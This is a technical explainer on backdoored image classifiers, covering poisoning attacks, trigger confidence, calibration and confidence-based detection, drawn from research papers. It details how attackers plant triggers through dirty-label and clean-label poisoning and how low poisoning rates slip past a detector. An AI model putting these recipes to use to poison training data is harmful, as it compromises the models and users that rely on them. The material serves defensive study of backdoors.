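# Confidence and calibration in backdoored neural classifiers

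## What are backdoors, confidence and calibration?

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a trained classifier. When an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the classifier predicts a class that the attacker chose. On all other inputs it behaves normally. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a second image blended faintly into the first, a slight warp of the image or, in text, an odd word or a particular style. Inputs with the trigger are called triggered inputs, and those without it are called clean inputs. Attackers usually plant the rule by poisoning, which means altering some of the classifier's training examples.

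Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, extended the attack to neural networks. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored traffic-sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 95% probability matters as well as the wrong label. A classifier assigns a probability to each prediction, and triggered inputs tend to get very high probabilities because the trigger outweighs the rest of the input. Defenders have tried to use this high confidence as a sign of a backdoor. Most of their tests use a few quantities that anyone can compute from a classifier's output.

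### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) backdoored a classifier that sorts 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes. They took 600 of about 50,000 training images, stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed their labels to 7. Then they trained a network on the full set as usual. The 600 altered images are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set, about 1.2%, is the poisoning rate. The target class is 7. For a stamped image of a 3, the source class is 3.

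This is dirty-label poisoning, since the attacker relabels the samples. A stamped 3 labeled 7 has a different label from thousands of ordinary 3s, and the square is the only feature that accounts for the difference. The network learned to associate the square with the label 7, and classified 99.86% of triggered test digits as 7.

That figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier, $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for its true class and $t$ for the target class:

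$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out the real 7s, which the model should call 7 anyway.

Dirty labels make an attack easier to detect, because a person who looks at the samples can see that the labels are wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that a simple filter can find some of the poisoned samples. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how probable each image's label was. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the least probable labels.

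Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. But stamping the images is not enough. When Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the images in a class, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A stamped bird labelled "bird" still looks like a bird, so the network can learn to classify it without the stamp. They made the images harder to recognise before stamping them, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small perturbation computed to mislead a separate classifier. With 75 perturbed images, the ASR passed 50% for half the classes.

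The standard check on a new classifier is its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on clean test inputs. This check misses both kinds of poisoning because a clean test set contains no triggers and so never activates the hidden rule. The backdoored digit classifier of Gao and colleagues scored 98.86%, slightly above the 98.62% of a network trained on unaltered data. Gu and colleagues backdoored a digit classifier for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target class, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. The clean-label attacks also had no visible effect on test accuracy, unless the attacker poisoned the whole target class.

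Cruder poisoning, such as random mislabelling, noticeably lowers accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared it with a backdoor attack on a logistic regression trained to classify handwritten digits. Giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels cut accuracy from 90.1% to 83.0%. Stamping a white square on 20% of the images and relabelling them as one class left accuracy at 89.8%, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8%. Logistic regression is much simpler than a neural network, so the concealment does not depend on depth.

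### From logits to confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A model might output logits of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model predicts the first class, and its confidence is the probability of that class, 0.936.

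The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Here, the first class has a margin of 4 − 1 = 3. The margin of the true class is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the label is the first class, the loss is −ln 0.936, or 0.066. If the label is the second class, the model is confidently wrong and the loss is much higher, about 3.1.

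Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the classes. In bits, it is the sum of $-p_k \log_2 p_k$ over the classes, which in the example is 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.40. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 3.32 when ten classes share it equally.

Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction as it was and changes everything else:

| Logits | Confidence | Margin of first class | Loss if first class is right | Loss if second class is right | Entropy |
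|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 3 | 0.066 | 3.1 | 0.40 bits |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.997 | 6 | 0.003 | 6.0 | 0.03 bits |

Confidence also saturates as the margin grows. In a ten-class model, a margin of 10 guarantees confidence above 0.9995, so inputs with margins of 10 and 30 both have a confidence of 1.00 when rounded to two decimal places. The difference is still visible in the margins, which is one reason for defenders to work with logits when they can get them.

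### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence of 0.9 looks like a promise of being right nine times in ten. Calibration is the degree to which a model keeps that promise. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A single prediction is only right or wrong, so calibration is always a property of a model on some collection of inputs.

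To estimate calibration, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. They fall below it if the model is overconfident, meaning its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and above it if the model is underconfident.

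The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by how many of the $n$ predictions fall in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

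A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The same model was right 140 times out of 200, so if it had given every prediction a confidence of 0.7, its ECE would be exactly 0, but its confidence would no longer help anyone pick out the mistakes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as a way to cheat calibration.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low ECE either. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) perturbed test images to raise the model's confidence in wrong predictions and lower it in right ones, without changing the predicted labels. They proved that with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, this can raise the ECE as high as $1 - q/K$, which is 0.91 for a ten-class model that is right 90% of the time.

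When measuring the expected calibration error (ECE) of a backdoored model, the choice of inputs matters most. A clean test set contains no triggered inputs, so an ECE measured on it does not reflect the model's confidence when the trigger is present. If the model predicts the target class with 0.99 confidence on triggered inputs and is almost always wrong, its ECE on those inputs alone is close to 0.99.

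### Overconfidence without an attacker

Networks often assign high confidence to ordinary inputs, so high confidence alone is not a reliable sign of a backdoor. The loss is largely responsible. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by scaling up the logits, as in the lower row of the table above. The extra confidence is harmless on training examples that the network classifies correctly, but it also makes the network more confident in its wrong predictions on new inputs.

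Guo and colleagues gave this explanation in 2017, when the finding was a surprise. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet, then a standard design for images, was more accurate but much too confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting the loss, so its choice of classes improved even as its probabilities became less reliable. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks and in those with weaker regularisation (the penalties that restrain a network's weights), although the researchers did not claim to have shown causes.

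Recent work has found the same mechanism. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with several optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights. One optimiser, Muon, produced unusually large margins on the training data, where the ECE fell almost to zero, but the network was severely overconfident on test data. Fitting the training set too well may not be the only cause of overconfidence, since *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work showing that certain classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data.

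Not every modern network is overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image models were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that later models are underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. However, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models that answer questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident, including the larger ones.

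Backdoor research mostly uses the older kind of network. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they usually used ResNets and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In that setting many clean inputs also score close to 1, so high confidence is weak evidence of a trigger. Defenders therefore tend to look at how confidence behaves, such as how early in training it appears or, as in STRIP, whether it survives when they blend other images into the input.

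### Three places to look

A defender can look for unusual confidence in the training samples, in the inputs to a deployed model, or in the trained model itself. The options depend mostly on which of these the defender has.

Defences that check training samples need the training set and usually the means to train a network on it. They try to find and remove the poisoned samples, or to undo what the network learned from them. Some take only the poisoned dataset as input. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists one such method, which isolates samples whose loss falls unusually early. Someone who downloads a finished model usually does not have its training set.

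Checking inputs requires much less of the defender. Gao and colleagues assume that the defender can read the model's output probabilities and has a small set of clean samples, but no triggered ones. The test gives each input a score and flags those on the wrong side of a threshold. Its two error rates are the false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean inputs that it flags as triggered, and the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered inputs that it fails to flag. The defender can set the FRR in advance by choosing a threshold that flags, say, 1% of the clean samples. The FAR depends on the attack, and the defender can't measure it without triggered inputs.

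A small FRR can still be a burden. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a million inputs contain 100 triggered ones, and a test with an FRR of 1% wrongly rejects 9,999 clean inputs.

Checking the finished model means deciding, before deployment, whether it has a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, that the programme concentrated on this case because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes a defender who receives the model as an executable program with a few clean samples, and who knows some general types of trigger but not the one in use. Such a defender has to search for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor, or for some trace of it in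 how the model responds to clean inputs.

Most of these checks rely on clean data. Abad and colleagues call a clean holdout set a standard assumption in the field, but they consider it unrealistic to expect clean samples from the original training set when a model has spread through a public repository. They suggest that defences should work with other samples of the same kind. In *DeBackdoor*'s setting, the attacker supplies the clean samples with the model.

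## Why does a trigger make a classifier so certain?

In a dirty-label training set, nearly every sample with the trigger has the target label. A classifier that has learned this set well should therefore give the target class a probability near 1 whenever the trigger appears, and that confidence is well calibrated on the training data. The trigger also has to outweigh the rest of the image, so it must have a large effect on the logits.

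### Confidence that fits the training labels

Cross-entropy is lowest when a classifier's confidence matches the frequency of the label. Suppose that a share $s$ of the training samples with some feature have the label $t$, and that the classifier gives all of them the same probability $p$ for that class. Counting all other classes as one, the average loss on these samples is

$$-s \ln p - (1 - s) \ln(1 - p)$$

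and its lowest point is at $p = s$. If 80% of the samples have the label $t$, the best value of $p$ is 0.8. If all of them do, it is 1.

In the digit classifier that Gao and colleagues backdoored, all 600 images with the stamped square had the label 7. Clean images might occasionally contain such a square too. Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate, $\varepsilon$ the share of clean samples in which the trigger appears by accident, and $\pi$ the share of those accidental cases that belong to the target class. Then

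$$\Pr(t \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{\rho + (1-\rho)\,\varepsilon\,\pi}{\rho + (1-\rho)\,\varepsilon}$$

If the poisoning rate is 1.2%, the square appears by accident in one of every 10,000 clean images, and $\pi = 0.1$, the probability is 0.993. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it drops to 0.918. If the pattern never occurs in clean data, the probability is exactly 1 at any poisoning rate above zero, so an unusual pattern makes a better trigger than a common one.

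The same calculation applies when there is no attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in a large photo collection without changing the labels. Classifiers trained on these photos became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The researchers also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image made "deer" a more likely prediction, even though nobody had planted antlers as a trigger. They argue that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature.

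The formula treats the trigger as the only thing in the image, but a stamped 3 is still recognisably a 3. This makes no difference if the attacker has poisoned every class, because the stamped 3s in the training set are also labelled 7. If the attacker has poisoned only some classes, the training labels do not determine how stamped images from the other classes should be classified, so the prediction for those images depends on how the network generalises.

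### Overconfident relative to what?

Take 1,000 triggered images, 100 from each of ten classes, and a model that predicts the target class for all of them with a confidence of 0.99. Whether it is overconfident depends on the labels used for scoring:

| Labels used for scoring | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, all 1,000 images | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| True labels, without the 100 target-class images | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
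| The attacker's labels | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The model is, if anything, slightly underconfident when measured against the attacker's labels. A calibration check on a held-out part of the training set therefore won't reveal a problem, because the poisoned samples in that part also have the attacker's labels. For the same reason, a correction fitted to those samples shouldn't lower the model's confidence on triggered inputs.

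Correct labels help only if the test set contains enough triggered inputs. If 1% of the inputs carry the trigger and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the triggered inputs add only 0.01 × 0.89, or about 0.009, to the expected calibration error (ECE). Many clean networks have a larger ECE than that.

### How much a trigger has to add

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) works out what happens to a linear classifier's logits when a trigger and a real object in the same image support different classes. The label frequencies do not show this. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$.

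They assume that the trained classifier gives every sample, clean or poisoned, a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. Let $x_s$ be a clean image of source class $s$. Its source class leads the target class by at least $\tau$:

$$w_s \cdot x_s - w_t \cdot x_s \geq \tau$$

The attacker adds a trigger $v$ to the image and relabels it $t$. Now the target class has to lead:

$$w_t \cdot (x_s + v) - w_s \cdot (x_s + v) \geq \tau$$

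Adding the two inequalities cancels everything that involves the image and leaves the trigger's own contribution:

$$w_t \cdot v - w_s \cdot v \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger spends $\tau$ on cancelling the source class's lead and another $\tau$ on building a lead for the target class.

If $\tau$ is 5 and every bound holds exactly, the trigger shifts the difference between the two logits by 10. The last column gives the probability of the target class when the source class is its only rival:

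| Input | Target logit minus source logit | Probability of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean source-class image | −5 | 0.007 |
| The same image with the trigger | 5 | 0.993 |
| The trigger on a blank image | 10 | 0.99995 |
| The trigger on a target-class image | 15 | 0.9999997 |

With ten classes and nine equally strong rivals, margins of 5 and 10 give probabilities of 0.943 and 0.9996.

The bound requires a margin of only 5 for both clean images and triggered source-class images, so it does not make the triggered ones more confident. The trigger's extra strength shows when nothing in the image opposes it, as on the blank image. Wang and colleagues built the detector MM-BD on this idea, so it searches the whole input space for each class's largest margin.

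The argument has other limits even for a linear classifier. It compares two minimum values, and some clean images may have margins far above $\tau$. It also covers only the source classes the attacker sampled.

The cancellation fails in a deep network. A linear classifier's response to an image with a trigger is the sum of its responses to the image and to the trigger, but in a deep network the trigger's effect depends on the image around it, so the factor of 2 does not hold in general. A patch that replaces pixels instead of adding to them also removes some of the evidence for the source class, so it may need to contribute less.

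Wang and colleagues offer the derivation as one perspective on a broader hypothesis that the network overfits to the trigger because it is nearly the same every time. The features of an ordinary class vary much more. A "bird" class, for example, contains many species, seen from different angles and in different light. Under this hypothesis, overfitting to the trigger raises the target logit and lowers all the others.

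They tested this first on artificial data with two input values and three classes. Each class had 500 training samples in many scattered clusters, to imitate the variety of real classes. With only 10 poisoned samples, a small network reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 92%, and with 100 it reached 99%. The target class had an abnormally large maximum margin in both cases, and this was clearer with 100 poisoned samples.

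Another test compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one clean and one in which a single altered pixel triggered the class "deer". For each classifier, a search looked for the input with the highest "deer" logit. At that input, the other nine logits were much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one, even though the search was only maximizing the "deer" logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering the other logits raises confidence in "deer" just as well as raising the "deer" logit does.

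Poisoning also makes the target class larger, and class imbalance alone can make a clean network overconfident in its largest class. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained a network on a poisoned set with exactly 4,000 samples per class. The target class's margin still stood out. They also trained five models with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single sample. The margins of all classes shrank, but the target class's margin still stood out in all five models.

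### Why training keeps enlarging the margin

So far $\tau$ has been a fixed number, but training with cross-entropy keeps increasing a trigger's margin, for the same reason that it makes clean networks overconfident. With two classes, a sample with margin $m$ has a loss of $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. As the margin grows, the loss falls at a rate of $1/(1+e^m)$, which equals the probability assigned to the wrong class. The rate is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. If a feature separates the classes perfectly, training keeps increasing the margin, but more and more slowly.

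A toy model gives a sense of the pace. Let a single weight carry the trigger's whole effect, and let $k$ poisoned samples contain nothing else that helps or hinders the prediction. Under steady gradient descent from zero, the margin after time $T$ satisfies

$$e^m + m - 1 = kT$$

so it grows roughly as $\ln(kT)$. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. At any given time, ten times as many poisoned samples mean a margin about 2.3 higher. Real training has brakes that the toy model lacks, including penalties on large weights and a limited number of steps, as well as source-class features that pull the other way.

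Mixed labels would stop this growth, but the training samples that contain a dirty-label trigger usually all have the same label. If 606 training samples contained a pattern and 6 of them belonged to other classes, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $\ln(600/6)$, or 4.6, and would rise beyond it. Most natural features occur in more than one class. For example, both 8s and 9s have a closed loop at the top, so the network cannot keep lowering the loss by associating the loop more strongly with either class.

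### What a backdoor looks like inside a deep network

*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) shows geometrically how a trigger can completely override an image in a deep network. It starts with inputs that have only three values, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a trigger that sets $z$ to a fixed value $z_t$. Stamping the trigger on any input moves that input onto the plane $z = z_t$. If the attack always works, the classifier assigns every point on that plane to the target class, regardless of $x$ and $y$.

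Their theorem extends this to images. It assumes that the attack always succeeds and that no other pattern sets off the backdoor. The triggered inputs then occupy exactly one flat region of the input space,

$$\{x : Ax = b\}, \quad b = At,$$

where $A$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each stamped pixel and a 0 for every other, and $t$ here stands for the trigger's pixel values. The paper calls this region a hyperplane. Strictly, a nine-pixel trigger in a 784-pixel image fixes nine coordinates and leaves a flat slice of 775 dimensions.

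The theorem concerns only labels, so the target class could win by a margin of 0.1 or 20 everywhere on the slice. "Confidence" in the paper's title refers to trust in the training process, and the main experiments report accuracy and ASR rather than softmax probabilities.

We can learn more about margins from the account of how networks form such regions. Most image networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it is linear on either side of zero. Wang and colleagues backdoored a ResNet-18 with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons, so they could observe those neurons. The neurons' inputs fell on the positive side when the trigger was present, but not on clean inputs, or in a clean network with or without the trigger.

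A layer whose neurons all stay on the positive side acts as a linear function with unbounded output. A deep network may therefore come closest to the linear classifier of the $2\tau$ argument on triggered inputs. This inference is loose, because a group of neurons can behave linearly without the whole network being linear.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, NONE, that resets such neurons during training and discards the samples that activate them. It cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%. This result fits their explanation but does not test it separately, because discarding nearly all the poisoned samples would probably have removed the backdoor anyway.

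### The measured gap in confidence

The measured gap in confidence between poisoned and clean samples is small, though these arguments might suggest a wide one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Matters*, stamped a 4×4 square on CIFAR-10 images, varied the poisoning rate and recorded the network's average confidence on the poisoned training samples and on the clean training samples of the target class. As the poisoning rate rose, confidence on the clean samples stayed roughly level, while confidence on the poisoned samples climbed along with the attack success rate (ASR). When the ASR reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned samples and 0.92 on the clean ones.

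Four other attacks on CIFAR-10, three of them clean-label, produced a gap in the same direction. A revised version of the study, *Inspecting Prediction Confidence for Detecting Black-Box Backdoor Attacks* (2024), added a sixth attack. Every attack success rate was above 95%, and most poisoned samples had higher confidence than the clean samples of their class. But these are training samples, which the network has already fitted, and with an average confidence of 0.92, too many clean samples are close to 1 for a simple threshold to work.

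The researchers also compared the most and least confident samples of each class directly, using the network's internal representations. On CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, this wrongly flagged the clean model as backdoored.

DTInspector, a backdoor detector, takes the 50 most confident and 50 least confident training samples of each class, learns a small patch that changes the predictions on the most confident ones, and applies it to the least confident ones. In a class targeted by the attack, the patch works mostly by destroying the trigger, so it changes few predictions on the least confident samples. DTInspector used this difference to reach the right verdict in 20 of 21 combinations of attack and dataset.

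The study also includes a theorem that is meant to show why an effective backdoor needs high confidence. Let $g$ be the best clean classifier and $g_a$ the best backdoored one, and let $R$ be the expected loss on clean, correctly labelled data. With high probability,

$$R(g_a) - R(g) \leq C_n + 2 \sum_z a_z \sum_{x_i \in D_z} \left| \ell(g(x_i), z) - \ell(g_a(x_i), t) \right|$$

Here $a_z$ is the share of class $z$ that the attacker poisons, $D_z$ is the set of poisoned samples from that class, and $\ell$ is the loss. $C_n$ contains terms that depend on the number of training samples and the flexibility of the model. The sum measures how much each sample's loss under its original label differs from its loss under the attacker's. Wang and colleagues take a larger left side to mean that the ASR may be higher. They conclude that a high ASR is unlikely if the attacker poisons few samples and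 their losses barely differ between the two labels, because the bound is then small.

The theorem supports less than this. The left side of its inequality is extra loss on clean data, not the ASR, and a good backdoor keeps that loss near zero. The proof assumes that predictions on clean data do not change and that the trigger's effect on the image is small enough to ignore. The second assumption removes the one feature that lets a network tell poisoned samples from clean ones. And because the bound uses the absolute difference between losses, either unusually low or unusually high confidence on poisoned samples would enlarge it. The evidence for the confidence gap therefore comes mainly from the measurements.

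### Why clean examples strengthen the trigger

A network can become certain about a trigger only after it has identified the trigger as the reason for the label. Clean samples help it do this, sometimes to a surprising degree. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) is mostly about language models, but one experiment uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

The network first learned all ten digits correctly. The researchers then trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom-right corner and the label 7, together with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned, the network classified only 9.8% as 7.

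Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised the figure to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3% of the test digits as 7. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the rise. Longer training does not explain it either, since every run took the same number of steps.

The reason is that the poisoned samples are ambiguous. If every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the further training has both a patch and the label 7, the network can attribute the label to either the patch or the shapes of the digits. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shapes. The network almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean images, because both explanations lead to that prediction.

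Clarke and colleagues capture this in a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. One feature stands for the task, in this case the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, and the other for the trigger. The test inputs contain the trigger but not the task feature. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, the share of the poisoned behaviour that appears on such inputs is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

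where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the strength of the penalty on the task feature and on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the trigger is a small part of the input and needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 10,000 closely matched clean samples raises $L$ to 0.69. More clean data can raise it to at most 0.77, a limit set by the number of poisoned samples. Unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) leaves $L$ at 0.03.

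The experiment measures how often the network predicts 7, not how confident it is, so it offers only indirect evidence about certainty. It does suggest why ordinary poisoning works so well. When an attacker poisons 1% of a training set, the other 99% still provides contrast, because it includes thousands of images of the same classes without the trigger. A low poisoning rate therefore limits the attack less than it seems to, if there are enough poisoned samples.

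### When the effect is weak

Much of the evidence on weak backdoors consists of attack success rates (ASRs), which measure only how often the target class wins. A low ASR means that many triggered inputs have a negative margin for the target class. A high ASR does not guarantee high confidence, and some attackers design backdoors that succeed without it.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured how a network's margins depend on the number of poisoned samples in its training data. They stamped a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the set, so the number of poisoned samples varied by chance. The target class's margin on triggered images rose steadily with that number, while margins on clean images did not change. At a poisoning rate of 5%, where a random half contains about 1,250 poisoned samples, the margin on triggered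 images no longer depended on the number. It did again when they used smaller subsets, with about 750 poisoned samples each.

At the lower end, Wang and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate in the *Confidence Matters* experiments until DTInspector stopped working:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images out of 50,000 | ASR | Does DTInspector detect the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,500 | 96.3% | Yes |
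| 0.10% | 50 | 77.7% | Yes |
| 0.07% | 35 | 72.3% | Yes |
| 0.06% | 30 | 66.4% | No |
| 0.05% | 25 | 57.4% | No |

They describe the undetected backdoors as less effective. But a backdoor that works two times out of three could still be useful to an attacker, and it took only 30 images.

**Faint triggers.** One trigger in the *MM-BD* experiments is a chessboard pattern that brightens every other pixel by 3 steps out of 255. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images to give it an attack success rate of 99.9%, while a 3×3 patch of noise reached the same rate with 500. The chessboard raised activations only slightly above their clean level, and they suggest that the network compensates by spreading the effect over many neurons. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the target class's margin stood out in 6 of 10 models with the chessboard, compared with all 10 for each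 of the other triggers.

**Clean-label poisoning.** Every sample with the trigger still has the target label, so the label frequencies are the same, but the network can gain less by using the trigger. If the natural features already give a bird image a 0.99 probability of being a bird, the probability can rise by only 0.01, and the gradient on the trigger's weight is correspondingly small. For a dirty-label sample whose natural features point to another class, the probability can rise by nearly 1, and the gradient is about 100 times as large. Turner and colleagues used perturbations that leave more of the loss for the trigger to reduce.

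In networks that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger reduced accuracy much more in dirty-label attacks than in a clean-label attack. Clean accuracy was about 87%. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the trigger reduced this to 20% and 50% in two dirty-label attacks, but only to 76% in a clean-label attack with perturbed images. At 5%, accuracy fell to 13% and 11% with dirty labels and to 42% with clean labels.

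Margins follow the same pattern, with the target class's maximum margin standing out in more models as the attack success rate (ASR) rises. Wang and colleagues ran the perturbed clean-label attack at four poisoning rates. These must be shares of the target class, since the highest is 25% and each class is 10% of CIFAR-10. At 0.4%, the ASR was 11% and the margin stood out in 1 of 10 models. At 1.5%, the ASR was 65% and the margin stood out in 6 models. At 25%, the ASR was 94% and the margin stood out in all 10.

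## Does a backdoor change confidence on clean inputs?

In theory, a backdoor can leave a network's confidence on clean inputs unchanged. Confidence should change only if the network sometimes confuses clean and triggered inputs, or if poisoning changes the mix of clean examples it learns from. There is little evidence either way. Researchers routinely report the clean accuracy of backdoored models, but nobody seems to have published the expected calibration error (ECE) of matched clean and backdoored classifiers on clean inputs.

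### When the network always recognises the trigger

A network that always recognises the trigger can match its probabilities to the label frequencies of triggered and clean images separately. In a dirty-label attack, the clean images keep their correct labels, so the best probabilities for them are the same as a clean network's. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) similarly argues that a successful backdoor should not affect how well the model separates genuine images of the source and target classes.

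The label counts might seem to contradict this. Suppose an attacker stamps 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 500 from each class, and labels them all as the target class. The 500 that already belonged to the target class keep their label, so the target class gains 4,500 labels and every other class loses 500:

| Training images | Target class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| Labels before poisoning | 5,000 | 5,000 |
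| Labels after poisoning | 9,500 | 4,500 |
| Labels on triggered images | 5,000 | 0 |
| Labels on clean images | 4,500 | 4,500 |

The target class now has more than twice as many labels as any other, but all the extra labels are on triggered images. Class imbalance alone can make a network overconfident in its largest class. Here the clean images are still balanced across classes, so a network that recognises the trigger should not favour the target class on them.

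A small imbalance remains if the attacker takes all 5,000 images from the other nine classes. The target class then has 5,000 clean images and each other class about 4,444, which multiplies the target's odds on a clean image by 1.125. A probability of 0.01 becomes 0.0112.

### When the network misses some triggers

A faint trigger is harder to recognise. Take a clean image and consider all the training samples that the network cannot tell apart from it. Let $\pi$ now stand for the share of these that carry a trigger the network has missed. All of them have the target label. The other samples are clean, and they have the target label with frequency $p$, the probability that a clean network would give. The best probability for the target class is therefore

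$$p' = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,p$$

With $\pi = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$, the target class's probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, almost three times the clean value. The probabilities of all other classes shrink by 2%, so confidence in a correct prediction of one of those classes drops from 0.95 to 0.931.

This leak rarely changes a prediction, so accuracy barely moves. The target class overtakes the leading class only if their probabilities were already within $\pi/(1-\pi)$ of each other, or about 0.02. However, the loss on every clean image from a non-target class rises by −ln 0.98, which is also about 0.02.

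The size of the leak depends on how well the backdoor works. If the poisoning rate is $\rho$, the attacker draws evenly from all classes and the network misses a share $m$ of the triggers, then

$$\pi = \frac{\rho m}{1 - \rho + \rho m}$$

At a poisoning rate of 10%, a network that misses 5% of the triggers has a leak of 0.0055. It would have to miss about 18% of them for the leak to reach 0.02. If it misses them all, it treats triggered and clean images alike, so there is no backdoor. In that case $\pi$ is 0.1, and the target class's average probability over the training images is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is its share of the labels (9,500 out of 50,000).

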